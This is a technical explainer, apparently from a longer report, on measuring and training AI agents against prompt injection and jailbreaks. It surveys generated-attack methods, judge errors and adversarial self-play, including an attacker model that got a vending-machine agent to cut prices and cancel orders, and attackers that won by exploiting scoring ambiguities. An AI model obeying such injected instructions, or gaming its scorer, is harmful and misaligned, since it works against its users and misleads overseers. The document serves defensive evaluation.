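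Keeping test prompts secret has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check them for bad labels or near-copies, as they can with Young's printed examples or the repetitive public set that *Beyond AUROC* corrected. Testing can also expose the prompts. When a tester sends them to a company's online service, they pass through the company's computers and may end up in its logs. The tester then has to rely on a contract or the company's word that nobody will use them for training.

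A product team can use the same approach on a smaller scale. Someone who doesn't work on the fixes should keep the attacks, run the tests, return only an overall result, and record how many versions the team has tried. That record helps readers judge how much of the final score could come from choosing the version that happened to score best. The team can also limit hidden tests to release candidates and use its ordinary suite for daily work.

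The engineers will eventually need to see a hidden attack that got through, because leaving a known weakness in the product would be worse than spoiling the test. That attack then belongs in the regression suite, and the hidden set needs a replacement. But replacing only the attacks that got through would inflate the pass rate. If the product blocks 180 of 200 attacks and the team swaps the other 20 for fresh ones, the product will block about 18 of those too. The pass rate will rise from 90% to 99% without any change to the product. To avoid this, the team can retire the whole batch and draw a new one from the same sources, or report the result on fresh attacks separately.

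## Generated attacks and how much ground they cover

A team that retires its held-out attacks needs new ones. Skilled people write them slowly, but software can produce them in bulk. It can rewrite the team's existing attacks, select the most effective prompts from a large generated pool, or train a model to write attacks for one target. With any of these methods, thousands of new attacks may still use only a few strategies.

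### Rewriting known attacks

The simplest generator modifies a stored attack. A script can translate or encode the attack, and a language model can rephrase it or move it into another kind of document. The attacker's goal and the scoring rule stay the same, so a team can build these tests from its regression suite with little extra work. The strategy usually stays the same too, so the results mainly show how much a fix depends on wording.

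In *JailbreakRadar*, a 2025 paper from the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Chu, Liu and colleagues compared attacks that start from known prompts with attacks that don't. They ran 17 jailbreak methods on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. They then added eight defenses, nearly all filters, first one at a time and then all together. The table gives the average ASR for seven of the methods. The figures for AutoDAN and GCG cover only the five models whose weights the researchers could use.

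| Attack | How it produces prompts | No added defense | PromptGuard only | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Alters a hand-written jailbreak | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Alters hand-written jailbreaks | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Alters hand-written jailbreaks | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | Picks tokens using gradients | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | A language model revises each attempt after feedback | 64% | 56% | 16% |
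| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several revisions at once | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Disguises the request with harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |

LAA was the strongest attack on undefended models, but one small filter blocked it completely. PAIR and TAP were less successful on undefended models but kept most of their success against the same filter. Chu and colleagues explain that filters easily recognize prompts derived from a few hand-written originals because those prompts share patterns that ordinary requests lack. PAIR and TAP generate more varied and natural text from scratch.

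Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. GCG also uses feedback, but it produces odd strings of tokens, and a filter for statistically unusual text was enough to cut its ASR to 9%. DrAttack held up best, although the study classes it as an obfuscation method. The four methods that kept an ASR above 15% (the fourth is COLD, another feedback-based attack) need no stock prompt to start from and tend to produce natural text. The study didn't vary these two properties separately, so it doesn't show how much of the attacks' remaining success came from variety and how much from natural wording.

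Old jailbreak templates can badly mislead a tester. When researchers asked Llama 3.1 forbidden questions plainly, 39% got an answer that counted as a successful attack. When they wrapped the questions in any of three famous hand-written jailbreaks, the rate fell to 0%. The model probably recognized the templates. Light rewrites of those templates might have made it look just as safe.

### Selecting from a large pool

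Instead of altering old attacks, a team can generate far more new ones than it needs and keep the best. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a benchmark this way:

1. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Nasr and colleagues also used.
2. They ran four existing attack programs on every request, against four small models with downloadable weights, and pooled all the prompts that came out.
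3. They counted how many of the four models each prompt jailbroke.
4. They kept the 500 prompts with the highest counts.

They then sent these 500 prompts to ten models not used in the construction, and the average ASR was 81.8%. For 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, it was 53.1%, so selection added nearly 29 points. HarmBench's own requests reached 18.4%, and the best of the four attack programs reached 69.9% without selection.

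Because some requests are hard to get answered in any form, the top 500 prompts ranked by success covered only 77.5% of the original 200 requests. A second version of the benchmark first takes the best prompt for each request, then fills the remaining 300 places by success count. It covers every request, and its ASR is only 1.5 points lower.

A benchmark on which almost every prompt works is also worse at distinguishing between models. The version with the highest ASR separated 71% of model pairs, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A version that spreads its 500 prompts evenly across the requests had an ASR of 73.3% and separated 84%. A team checking whether its product has become safer since last month may therefore prefer the benchmark with weaker attacks.

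The procedure appeals to a team with a worn-out test set mainly because the team can run it again. Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the first, and it ranked the ten models in nearly the same order. The two benchmarks ranked 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models the same way (a Kendall's tau of 0.822). Removing one family of models from the construction also made little difference to the scores of larger or newer models from that family.

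The benchmark's "coverage" refers to harmful requests, so 200 requests that all used the same strategy would count as full coverage. The strategies are limited to those the four attack programs produce. Selection also favors prompts that work on many models, so it tends to discard attacks that would work only on the team's own product.

The paper's text puts every held-out model above 60%, but one of its tables lists a version of Llama 3 at 7.0%. That model's label matches the released version of Circuit Breakers, a defense that Nasr and colleagues later beat on 100% of HarmBench requests with an adaptive attack. If the two are the same defense, the freshly generated benchmark missed this weakness and made the defense look about as strong as an old static test would have. Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't replace red-teaming.

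### Training a model to write attacks

Unlike rewriting or selection, a trained generator can learn what works on a specific target. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompt injections. For each task, the model writes a group of attacks, each scored 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce attacks like those that scored above the group's average.

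This works badly against a strong defense. Suppose the group has 16 attacks and each has a 1% chance of success. There is about an 85% chance that all 16 fail, in which case every attack's score equals the average and the generator learns nothing. When an attack finally succeeds, training pushes the generator toward that attack's pattern. Later attacks resemble it more closely, and the generator becomes less likely to find anything else. This is mode collapse, the tendency of an attack generator to repeat a few strategies that already work.

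Yin and colleagues make two changes. The first rewards the generator for less predictable word choice whenever its output becomes too uniform, with a larger reward while successes are rare. The second gives successes extra weight in proportion to their rarity, up to about five times the normal weight. They tested both against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller relative of the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and averaged the single-try ASR over 13 datasets.

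| Training method | ASR on one try |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5% |
| Extra weight for rare successes | 9% |
| Reward for varied word choice | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier method | 48% |

RL-Hammer addresses the shortage of successful attacks differently, by training against an undefended model and a defended one together. RL-Hammer and PISmith were trained on the same 100 question-answering examples, and PISmith's attacks also worked on the 12 datasets not used in its training.

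A generator's success depends on the range of its training tasks as well as the length of its training. After training on office tasks alone, PISmith had an ASR of 38% against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, with ten tries per case. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer and less predictable agent tasks, the ASR against the same model rose to 75%.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes another trained generator, AutoInject. It reached an ASR of 21.88% against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, on which attack templates failed completely. It performed about as well as RL-Hammer with less access to the target and fewer queries. Many of its prompts also worked on other models, so a team could reuse them as static attacks with little effort.

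### Freshness, repeatability and cost

| | Rewriting | Selecting from a pool | Training a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fresh | The wording | The prompts, within the strategies of the attack programs | The prompts, which are fitted to the target but may repeat one strategy |
| Repeatability | High if the team saves the rewrites | High, since every product gets the same prompts | Low between training runs |
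| Cost | Low | High to build, then one response per prompt | High for each new target, then low per attack |

Zhang and colleagues argue that results from attacks run separately on each model are hard to compare, because the models face different prompts and often different computing budgets, and small changes in the setup can shift the ASR a lot. A saved set of prompts avoids this problem, but like any other held-out set, it becomes less useful with repeated use. A team could use a saved set to compare versions of its product during development, then test on a newly generated one before a release.

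Search attacks such as TAP, which write a new attack for each case, take the most computation per attack. He et al. calculate that running two such searches on 420 AgentDojo cases could take up to 209,160 agent runs for every defense tested. A generator can be trained once and used on many cases, so it is the practical choice for anyone who needs thousands of attacks.

### More successful attacks, but weaker training data

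A generator that repeats one working strategy is good enough for an attacker, but a defender who uses its output for testing or training needs the other strategies as well. The *PIPETTE* paper (He et al.) examines whether a generator that successfully attacks more tasks also produces better training data for the defender.

The attack generators PISmith and RL-Hammer each trained for 250 steps on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn, and every attack that worked was kept. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap was smaller against Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith compromised 27.32% of the tasks and RL-Hammer 25.18%.

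They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when the same content was clean. In reinforcement learning, it tries the attacked tasks and gets a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's task.

The test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks that were absent from training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers separating turns in a conversation. The others were TAP and the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst-case ASR, the highest of the three rates, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets. The last column gives results for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own generator.

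| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's larger collections produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four settings. Only the first gap, 20 points, is large. The other three are one or two tasks each, and one of them favors PISmith. If we treat the two sets of 40 results as independent samples, the 20-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 41 points, so it could just about be chance. Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a narrower interval. However, the interval doesn't include random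 variation between training runs, so repeating the training could change the result.

The more robust agent in the first row was also less useful. After training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 54.6% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 60.8% after training on PISmith's and 61.9% before any training. An agent that gives up more often has fewer chances to be hijacked, which might explain part of the 20 points.

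The experiment is therefore good evidence that more successful attacks don't necessarily make better training data, but only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training than RL-Hammer's.

### Counting strategies instead of texts

He and colleagues suspect that the extra successes came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks. Both generators have features meant to vary their attacks, but these features measure the text rather than the strategy. PISmith encourages less predictable words. RL-Hammer has optional rewards for attacks that share few phrases or differ in overall meaning, but its developers found that it could earn these rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences while keeping the same strategy.

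Measuring strategies takes more work. The *PIPETTE* method has four steps:

1. **Extract the strategies.** A language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more short records. Each contains a name, the relevant passage, and an explanation of how that passage redirects the agent, without details of the task. An attack that claims the user's task is finished and then presents the attacker's task as a to-do item would get two records.
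2. **Learn a dictionary.** A program turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for 32 basic vectors from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations, using only a few for each. A language model gives each basic vector a name and description, based on the records closest to it, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. **Score an unseen attack.** The program extracts the new attack's strategies and finds the dictionary entries that best rebuild them. A second language model reads the descriptions of the top five and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. The rating becomes a score between 0 (unexplained) and 1 (fully explained).
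4. **Reward what the dictionary can't explain.** While PIPETTE-Red trains, a successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 minus its score, and a failed attack earns none. If two attacks succeed with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, their extra rewards are 0.1 and 0.8.

The second step is sparse dictionary learning, a standard method. The columns of *X* are the explanations, and the program chooses a dictionary *D* and weights Γ that minimize ½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second the use of many entries at once. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds its dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding those from attacks that scored below 0.5. A new strategy therefore soon stops earning the extra reward, and the generator can't cycle back to an older one.

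To check for mode collapse, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each generator's attacks as the collections grew, and scored how well each dictionary explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stalled or drifted downward after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE-Red's score kept rising for longer and reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

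These plateaus are consistent with later successes adding little that was new, but the scores need careful interpretation. A growing collection can't lose strategies, so PISmith's decline must come from the measure. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies dominate the dictionary's fit, which would leave less room for rare ones. The 1-to-5 scale is also uneven. The grader gives a 2 to any attack whose components are between 30% and 75% explained, then subtracts a point if a critical component is missing. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary covers a fifth of all strategies. ChatInject is a single family of attacks, so a high score on it is weak evidence about the coverage of other families.

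Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, as well as how many attacks succeeded. Asking about techniques is better, but the answer depends on how finely the vendor divides them. He et al. set the number of entries at 32 after also trying 16 and 64, so their method doesn't determine how many strategies exist. Estimating how many strategies remain undiscovered is a separate statistical problem.

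### PIPETTE under adaptive attack

Agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. Strategy coverage may not be the only reason. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 tasks per step and the other generators on four, so it encountered each task about three times as often. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. A fairer test would give every generator the same schedule and train the agents on equal numbers of attacks.

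Fine-tuning on these attacks still made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Llama's completion rate fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. PIPETTE's second half, PIPETTE-Blue, is meant to prevent this. It trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the retrieved text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also compares how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection and if it had been told to obey it. It then reinforces the tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it. With both halves, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before training.

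The table compares the full method with earlier defenses on the 40 tasks. SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign both rely on added training, and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by their source.

| Model | Defense | ASR under TAP | ASR under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
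| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

Genetic search revealed a difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE that static attacks did not. On Qwen3.6-27B, both defenses had an average ASR of about 0.5% over five static attacks on AgentDojo. Genetic search hijacked the SecOPD agent on 12 of the 40 tasks and the PIPETTE agent on two, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Under attack, the Qwen agent with PIPETTE finished the user's task in 90% of these cases, down from 97.5% with no defense.

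Static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on all of these tasks, but the adaptive attackers were weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the adaptive attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model can succeed where weaker ones fail completely.

The searches also used their published prompts unchanged, with no information about how PIPETTE works. The test was therefore iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive, although He and colleagues assume an attacker who is both. Knowing the defense's design had helped the search against MELON. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's two checks could try to make a harmful action look like part of the user's request. The 0% to 10% range is best read as a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve until somebody tests such an attack with a stronger attacking model.

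The test setting was also partly familiar to the agents. AgentDyn builds on AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. They have no tasks in common, but some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

### Errors by automated judges

When a generator produces thousands of attacks, a program has to check which ones worked. AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check the state of the simulated office, for example whether money went to the attacker's account. Many other tests use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes make the results less accurate in both fixed and generated tests, but in a generated test they also affect which attacks are included.

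Suppose a pool holds 10,000 prompts and 500 of them work. A judge correctly passes all 500 and wrongly passes 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 prompts. Nearly half of the prompts the team keeps then don't work, although the judge was right more than 95% of the time. The top prompts in *Jailbreak Distillation* had succeeded on four models. Requiring this would remove nearly all the prompts that don't work if the judge's errors were independent across models, but they often won't be. If a judge tends to pass dramatic stories that contain no usable instructions, it can wrongly pass a prompt that elicits such stories on all four models, and again on the held-out models. Zhang and colleagues chose a judge that agrees well with people, but agreement on typical responses doesn't guarantee agreement on responses to the selected prompts.

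Training can make this worse because the judge's verdict is the generator's only reward, so training reinforces attacks the judge wrongly counts as successes as strongly as attacks that work. On the 13 datasets in the main *PISmith* comparison, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each attack had worked. On AgentDojo, where code makes that check, PISmith's single-try ASR was lower, between 24% and 64%. The agent tasks are also much harder and the target models differ, so the gap doesn't measure the judge's errors.

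A judge can also miss successful attacks, especially when the success takes an unfamiliar form. Selection then drops these attacks, and training steers the generator away from them. The lost attacks mostly use unusual strategies, which a regression suite is most likely to lack, and missing them makes the product look safer than it is.

AgentDojo's code counts PIPETTE's hijackings, so the count doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but PIPETTE's measure of novelty does. If the model that extracts strategies describes one strategy in two different ways, the generator can earn the extra reward for novelty by repeating itself. He et al. acknowledge that they have not compared the grader's ratings with human ones.

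Chu and colleagues checked several methods of judging attack success against human labels. Matching refusal phrases and using a simple language-model judge were useful but not ideal. They had GPT-4 Turbo assess three aspects of each response instead, which agreed better with the human labels but still made mistakes. The definition of success also mattered. Without any jailbreak, 42% of their forbidden questions counted as successes, largely because models freely answered questions in categories such as political activities and impersonation.

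If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the measured ASR:

true ASR = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, a measured ASR of 12% corrects to about 8%. The team has to estimate both error rates from the generator's own output, by having people label a random sample of the responses the judge counted as successes and another of those it rejected. Error rates from an ordinary benchmark would be too low, because the generator has fitted its attacks to the judge over thousands of attempts. Scoring the finished test with a different judge from the one that guided the generator also reduces the problem, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

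## Training models against an attacker that keeps learning

StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, were trained on attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. A developer can instead run an attacker during training that looks for a new attack whenever the model learns to resist the last one. OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2026 with an attack model called GPT-Red.

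### The min-max objective

Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the standard formula for this kind of training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), a paper on image classifiers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a photograph and *y* for its correct label. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set *S*, such as tiny adjustments to each pixel. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training photographs. The inner part finds the permitted change that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss from those worst changes. Training then repeats both parts, because the adjusted model will usually have a different worst change.

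Training on a fixed list of attacks leaves out the inner search. The developer chooses the attacks before training and lowers the model's average loss on them, so the attacks don't change to target the weaknesses the model still has by the end.

Suppose three attack strategies succeed against a model 60%, 30% and 50% of the time. Training on a list that contains only the first strategy can reduce the 60% to zero, after which the model learns nothing more from the list. If the attacks come from a search that can produce the first two strategies, the search will switch to the second once the first falls below 30%, and training can continue until both rarely work. The third strategy may still work half the time, because the search never produces it.

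The model therefore learns to resist attacks that the inner search can find, plus any others it happens to learn to resist. Madry and colleagues started their search from many random points and it ended at similar losses, which suggested that other gradient attacks would do little better. Text is harder to search because the permitted attacks include any passage that an attacker could write in an email or web page.

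### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red is a language model that learns to attack through reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues call their method self-play, because the attacker and a group of defender models train against one another. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the response from one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
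3. GPT-Red receives the information it needs, such as the user's latest message. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits one final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both models. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
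7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. A defender that notices the attack and abandons the user's task denies GPT-Red a reward but doesn't earn the full reward, so training encourages it to keep working on the task. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

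The validity checks limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could do. Someone who controls a web page can change its text, but not how the assistant's search tool works. Without the checks, GPT-Red could win by editing things no outsider can reach, and the defender would train on impossible attacks. Ordinary code enforces some limits, such as length and format, and a language model judges others. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject implausible conversations and requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate or reword it. Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective after looking at the results, but they give no error rate.

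The attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one task, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring code counted as a violation. Wallace et al. write that their attackers often use such ambiguous cases. A defender trained on these cases may learn how the code applies a vague rule without becoming harder to manipulate.

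### One defender or many

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attack that works on the only defender earns the reward every time, so the attacker gains nothing by trying others. PIPETTE's novelty reward was meant to prevent this kind of mode collapse.

Adding more defenders changes this if they have different weaknesses. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time on three of nine defenders and never on the other six. An attacker that always uses it succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker that tests each defender and then picks a suitable attack could succeed far more often.

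Wallace et al. trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had learned to fit them to particular models. But this doesn't show how many strategies it used, because one strategy can need different wording for different models. Wallace et al. judged the variety of attacks within a single scenario from their own reading, whereas PIPETTE's researchers tried to count strategies.

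In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared a learning attacker with two attackers that didn't train, only one of which could practice on the defender before submitting an attack. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out direct injections. This is the paper's clearest evidence for training the attacker along with the defender, although it covers only direct injection and a smaller model. Even the untrained attackers wrote their own attacks, so the experiment did not test a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks.

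The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system's instructions early on, and only later found a more complex strategy, in which the injected text imitates the defender's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker were more successful against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker wasn't just cycling through tricks and forgetting them.

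For the full-scale run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. This took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red that the finished attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it tried from a 2025 prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Being able to test drafts accounts for part of that gap. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote attacks without testing them and did much better when it could test drafts first.

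GPT-Red also worked against the real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### Testing GPT-5.6

In the last stage, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote after GPT-Red had finished its own training. The description of GPT-5.6's training does not mention updating GPT-Red as GPT-5.6 improved. The contest between attacker and defender has continued mostly from one model generation to the next. OpenAI used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train its earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

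Wallace and colleagues ran five kinds of test for indirect injection. The first three rows show the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted, and the range covers all three rows together.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | The stronger attacks, since training used only the weaker half | Above 50%, up to 89% |
| Held-out datasets | One dataset from each domain, such as web search | Above 50%, up to 89% |
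| Held-out domain | All coding tasks in which an agent uses tools | Above 50%, up to 89% |
| Attack exercise | Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, with practice on the target | ASR below 4% |
| Replayed human attacks | Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | 100% resisted, after correcting one misgraded case |

Splitting the attacks by strength is a harder test than splitting them at random. Wallace et al. ranked each attack by its average success against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. An attack can rank high because it exploits weaknesses specific to the defender model, so another model might resist it without extra training. That could raise GPT-5.6's score from the start, but it can't explain why the score kept rising during training. The two halves still came from the same attacker and probably shared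 many strategies.

The coding result is better evidence that robustness carries over to unfamiliar work. Gemini 2.5 had gained little protection against TAP on an unfamiliar tool, but GPT-5.6 became more robust on coding tasks even though its attack training had included none. Even in the best held-out result, 89%, about one attack in nine succeeded. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noise in the tests can keep any model below 100%.

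In the exercise, the attacker could revise its attempts, and OpenAI left out the external safeguards that protect its products. Both choices make the test harder to pass. However, GPT-Red had also written the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so the model had already trained on GPT-Red's style of attack. In addition, GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. The min-max formula requires the worst attack on the finished model, and a copy of GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6 would come closer to finding it.

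The perfect score on human attacks is the weakest evidence of how the model would handle new ones. People had written these attacks for earlier models, and the test only replayed them. In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-Red, human attacks had succeeded in 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1, so there was little room for improvement.

GPT-5.6 also did well against direct injection. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. These attacks came from an attacker that had specialized in the strategy during an earlier training run. The result shows that training can nearly eliminate a known strategy, even a sophisticated one that once worked almost every time.

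The training may have helped less against jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, against adaptive jailbreaks of this kind. It performed about as well as its recent predecessors, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (the safety report published with a model) for the August update. OpenAI cautions that it was still revising the test, and it ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting.

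### The same models against outsiders' attacks

OpenAI ran all the tests in the table itself. Its competitor Anthropic published a less favorable comparison in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, using attacks from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and its 1,130 attacks had worked across several models. Within 15 attempts, the ASR was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5, and 2.0% for Opus 5.

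The comparison suggests that the latest round of training added little protection against these particular attacks. It doesn't show that such training is useless, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and had an interest in the outcome. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The attacks were also replays, so nobody revised them to fit GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.

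The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. The first column of figures comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which reports OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests, and the second comes from Anthropic's card.

| Model | OpenAI's tests, ASR per attempt | Gray Swan attacks, ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
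| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The smaller models may have learned to resist GPT-Red as well as Sol did without becoming as good at resisting other attackers. The difference in scoring could also explain some of the reversal. If every attempt in every scenario had a 2.94% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once within 15 attempts about 36% of the time. If a 3.77% average came from a few scenarios where the attack always succeeded, the rate within 15 attempts would stay near 4%.

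OpenAI continued the same training for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the ASR fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, including some from April 2026, the ASR within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Converting those two figures to single-attempt rates, assuming every attempt has an equal and independent chance of success, still gives only a 3.5-fold fall.

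Astra therefore also improved against outsiders' attacks, but apparently by much less than against attacks from the model that helped train it. OpenAI describes the Astra version in the Gray Swan test as "safeguards-enabled", so training may not explain all of the improvement.

OpenAI generated half the prompts in each of Astra's static jailbreak tests with an attacker that had supplied no training data. Other held-out attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training, adjusted their attacks over several messages. Astra did better than earlier models against these too. OpenAI built all these attackers, so they could all miss attacks that an outside team would find.

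Anthropic also trains its models against prompt injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain attacks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and its own results illustrate the problem. The table below covers four Claude models with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. In the coding test, Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional red teamers supplied the attacks, and each scenario had ten attempts.

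| Model | Replayed Gray Swan attacks, ASR within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 had the worst result on the replayed attacks and the best on the other two tests. Mythos 5 did well on the replayed attacks, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. The results may differ partly because the tests cover different kinds of work. Still, a company that chose a browser agent based only on the replayed attacks would have preferred Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5.

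Neither of the other two tests is a full adaptive attack on Opus 5. Shade had tuned its coding attacks on earlier models before Anthropic tried them on Opus 5. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but its description doesn't make clear how much the red teamers revised their attacks for each model. In a third test, on computer use, Shade tuned its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios. Its attacks succeeded in one scenario against Opus 5 and in seven against Opus 4.8.

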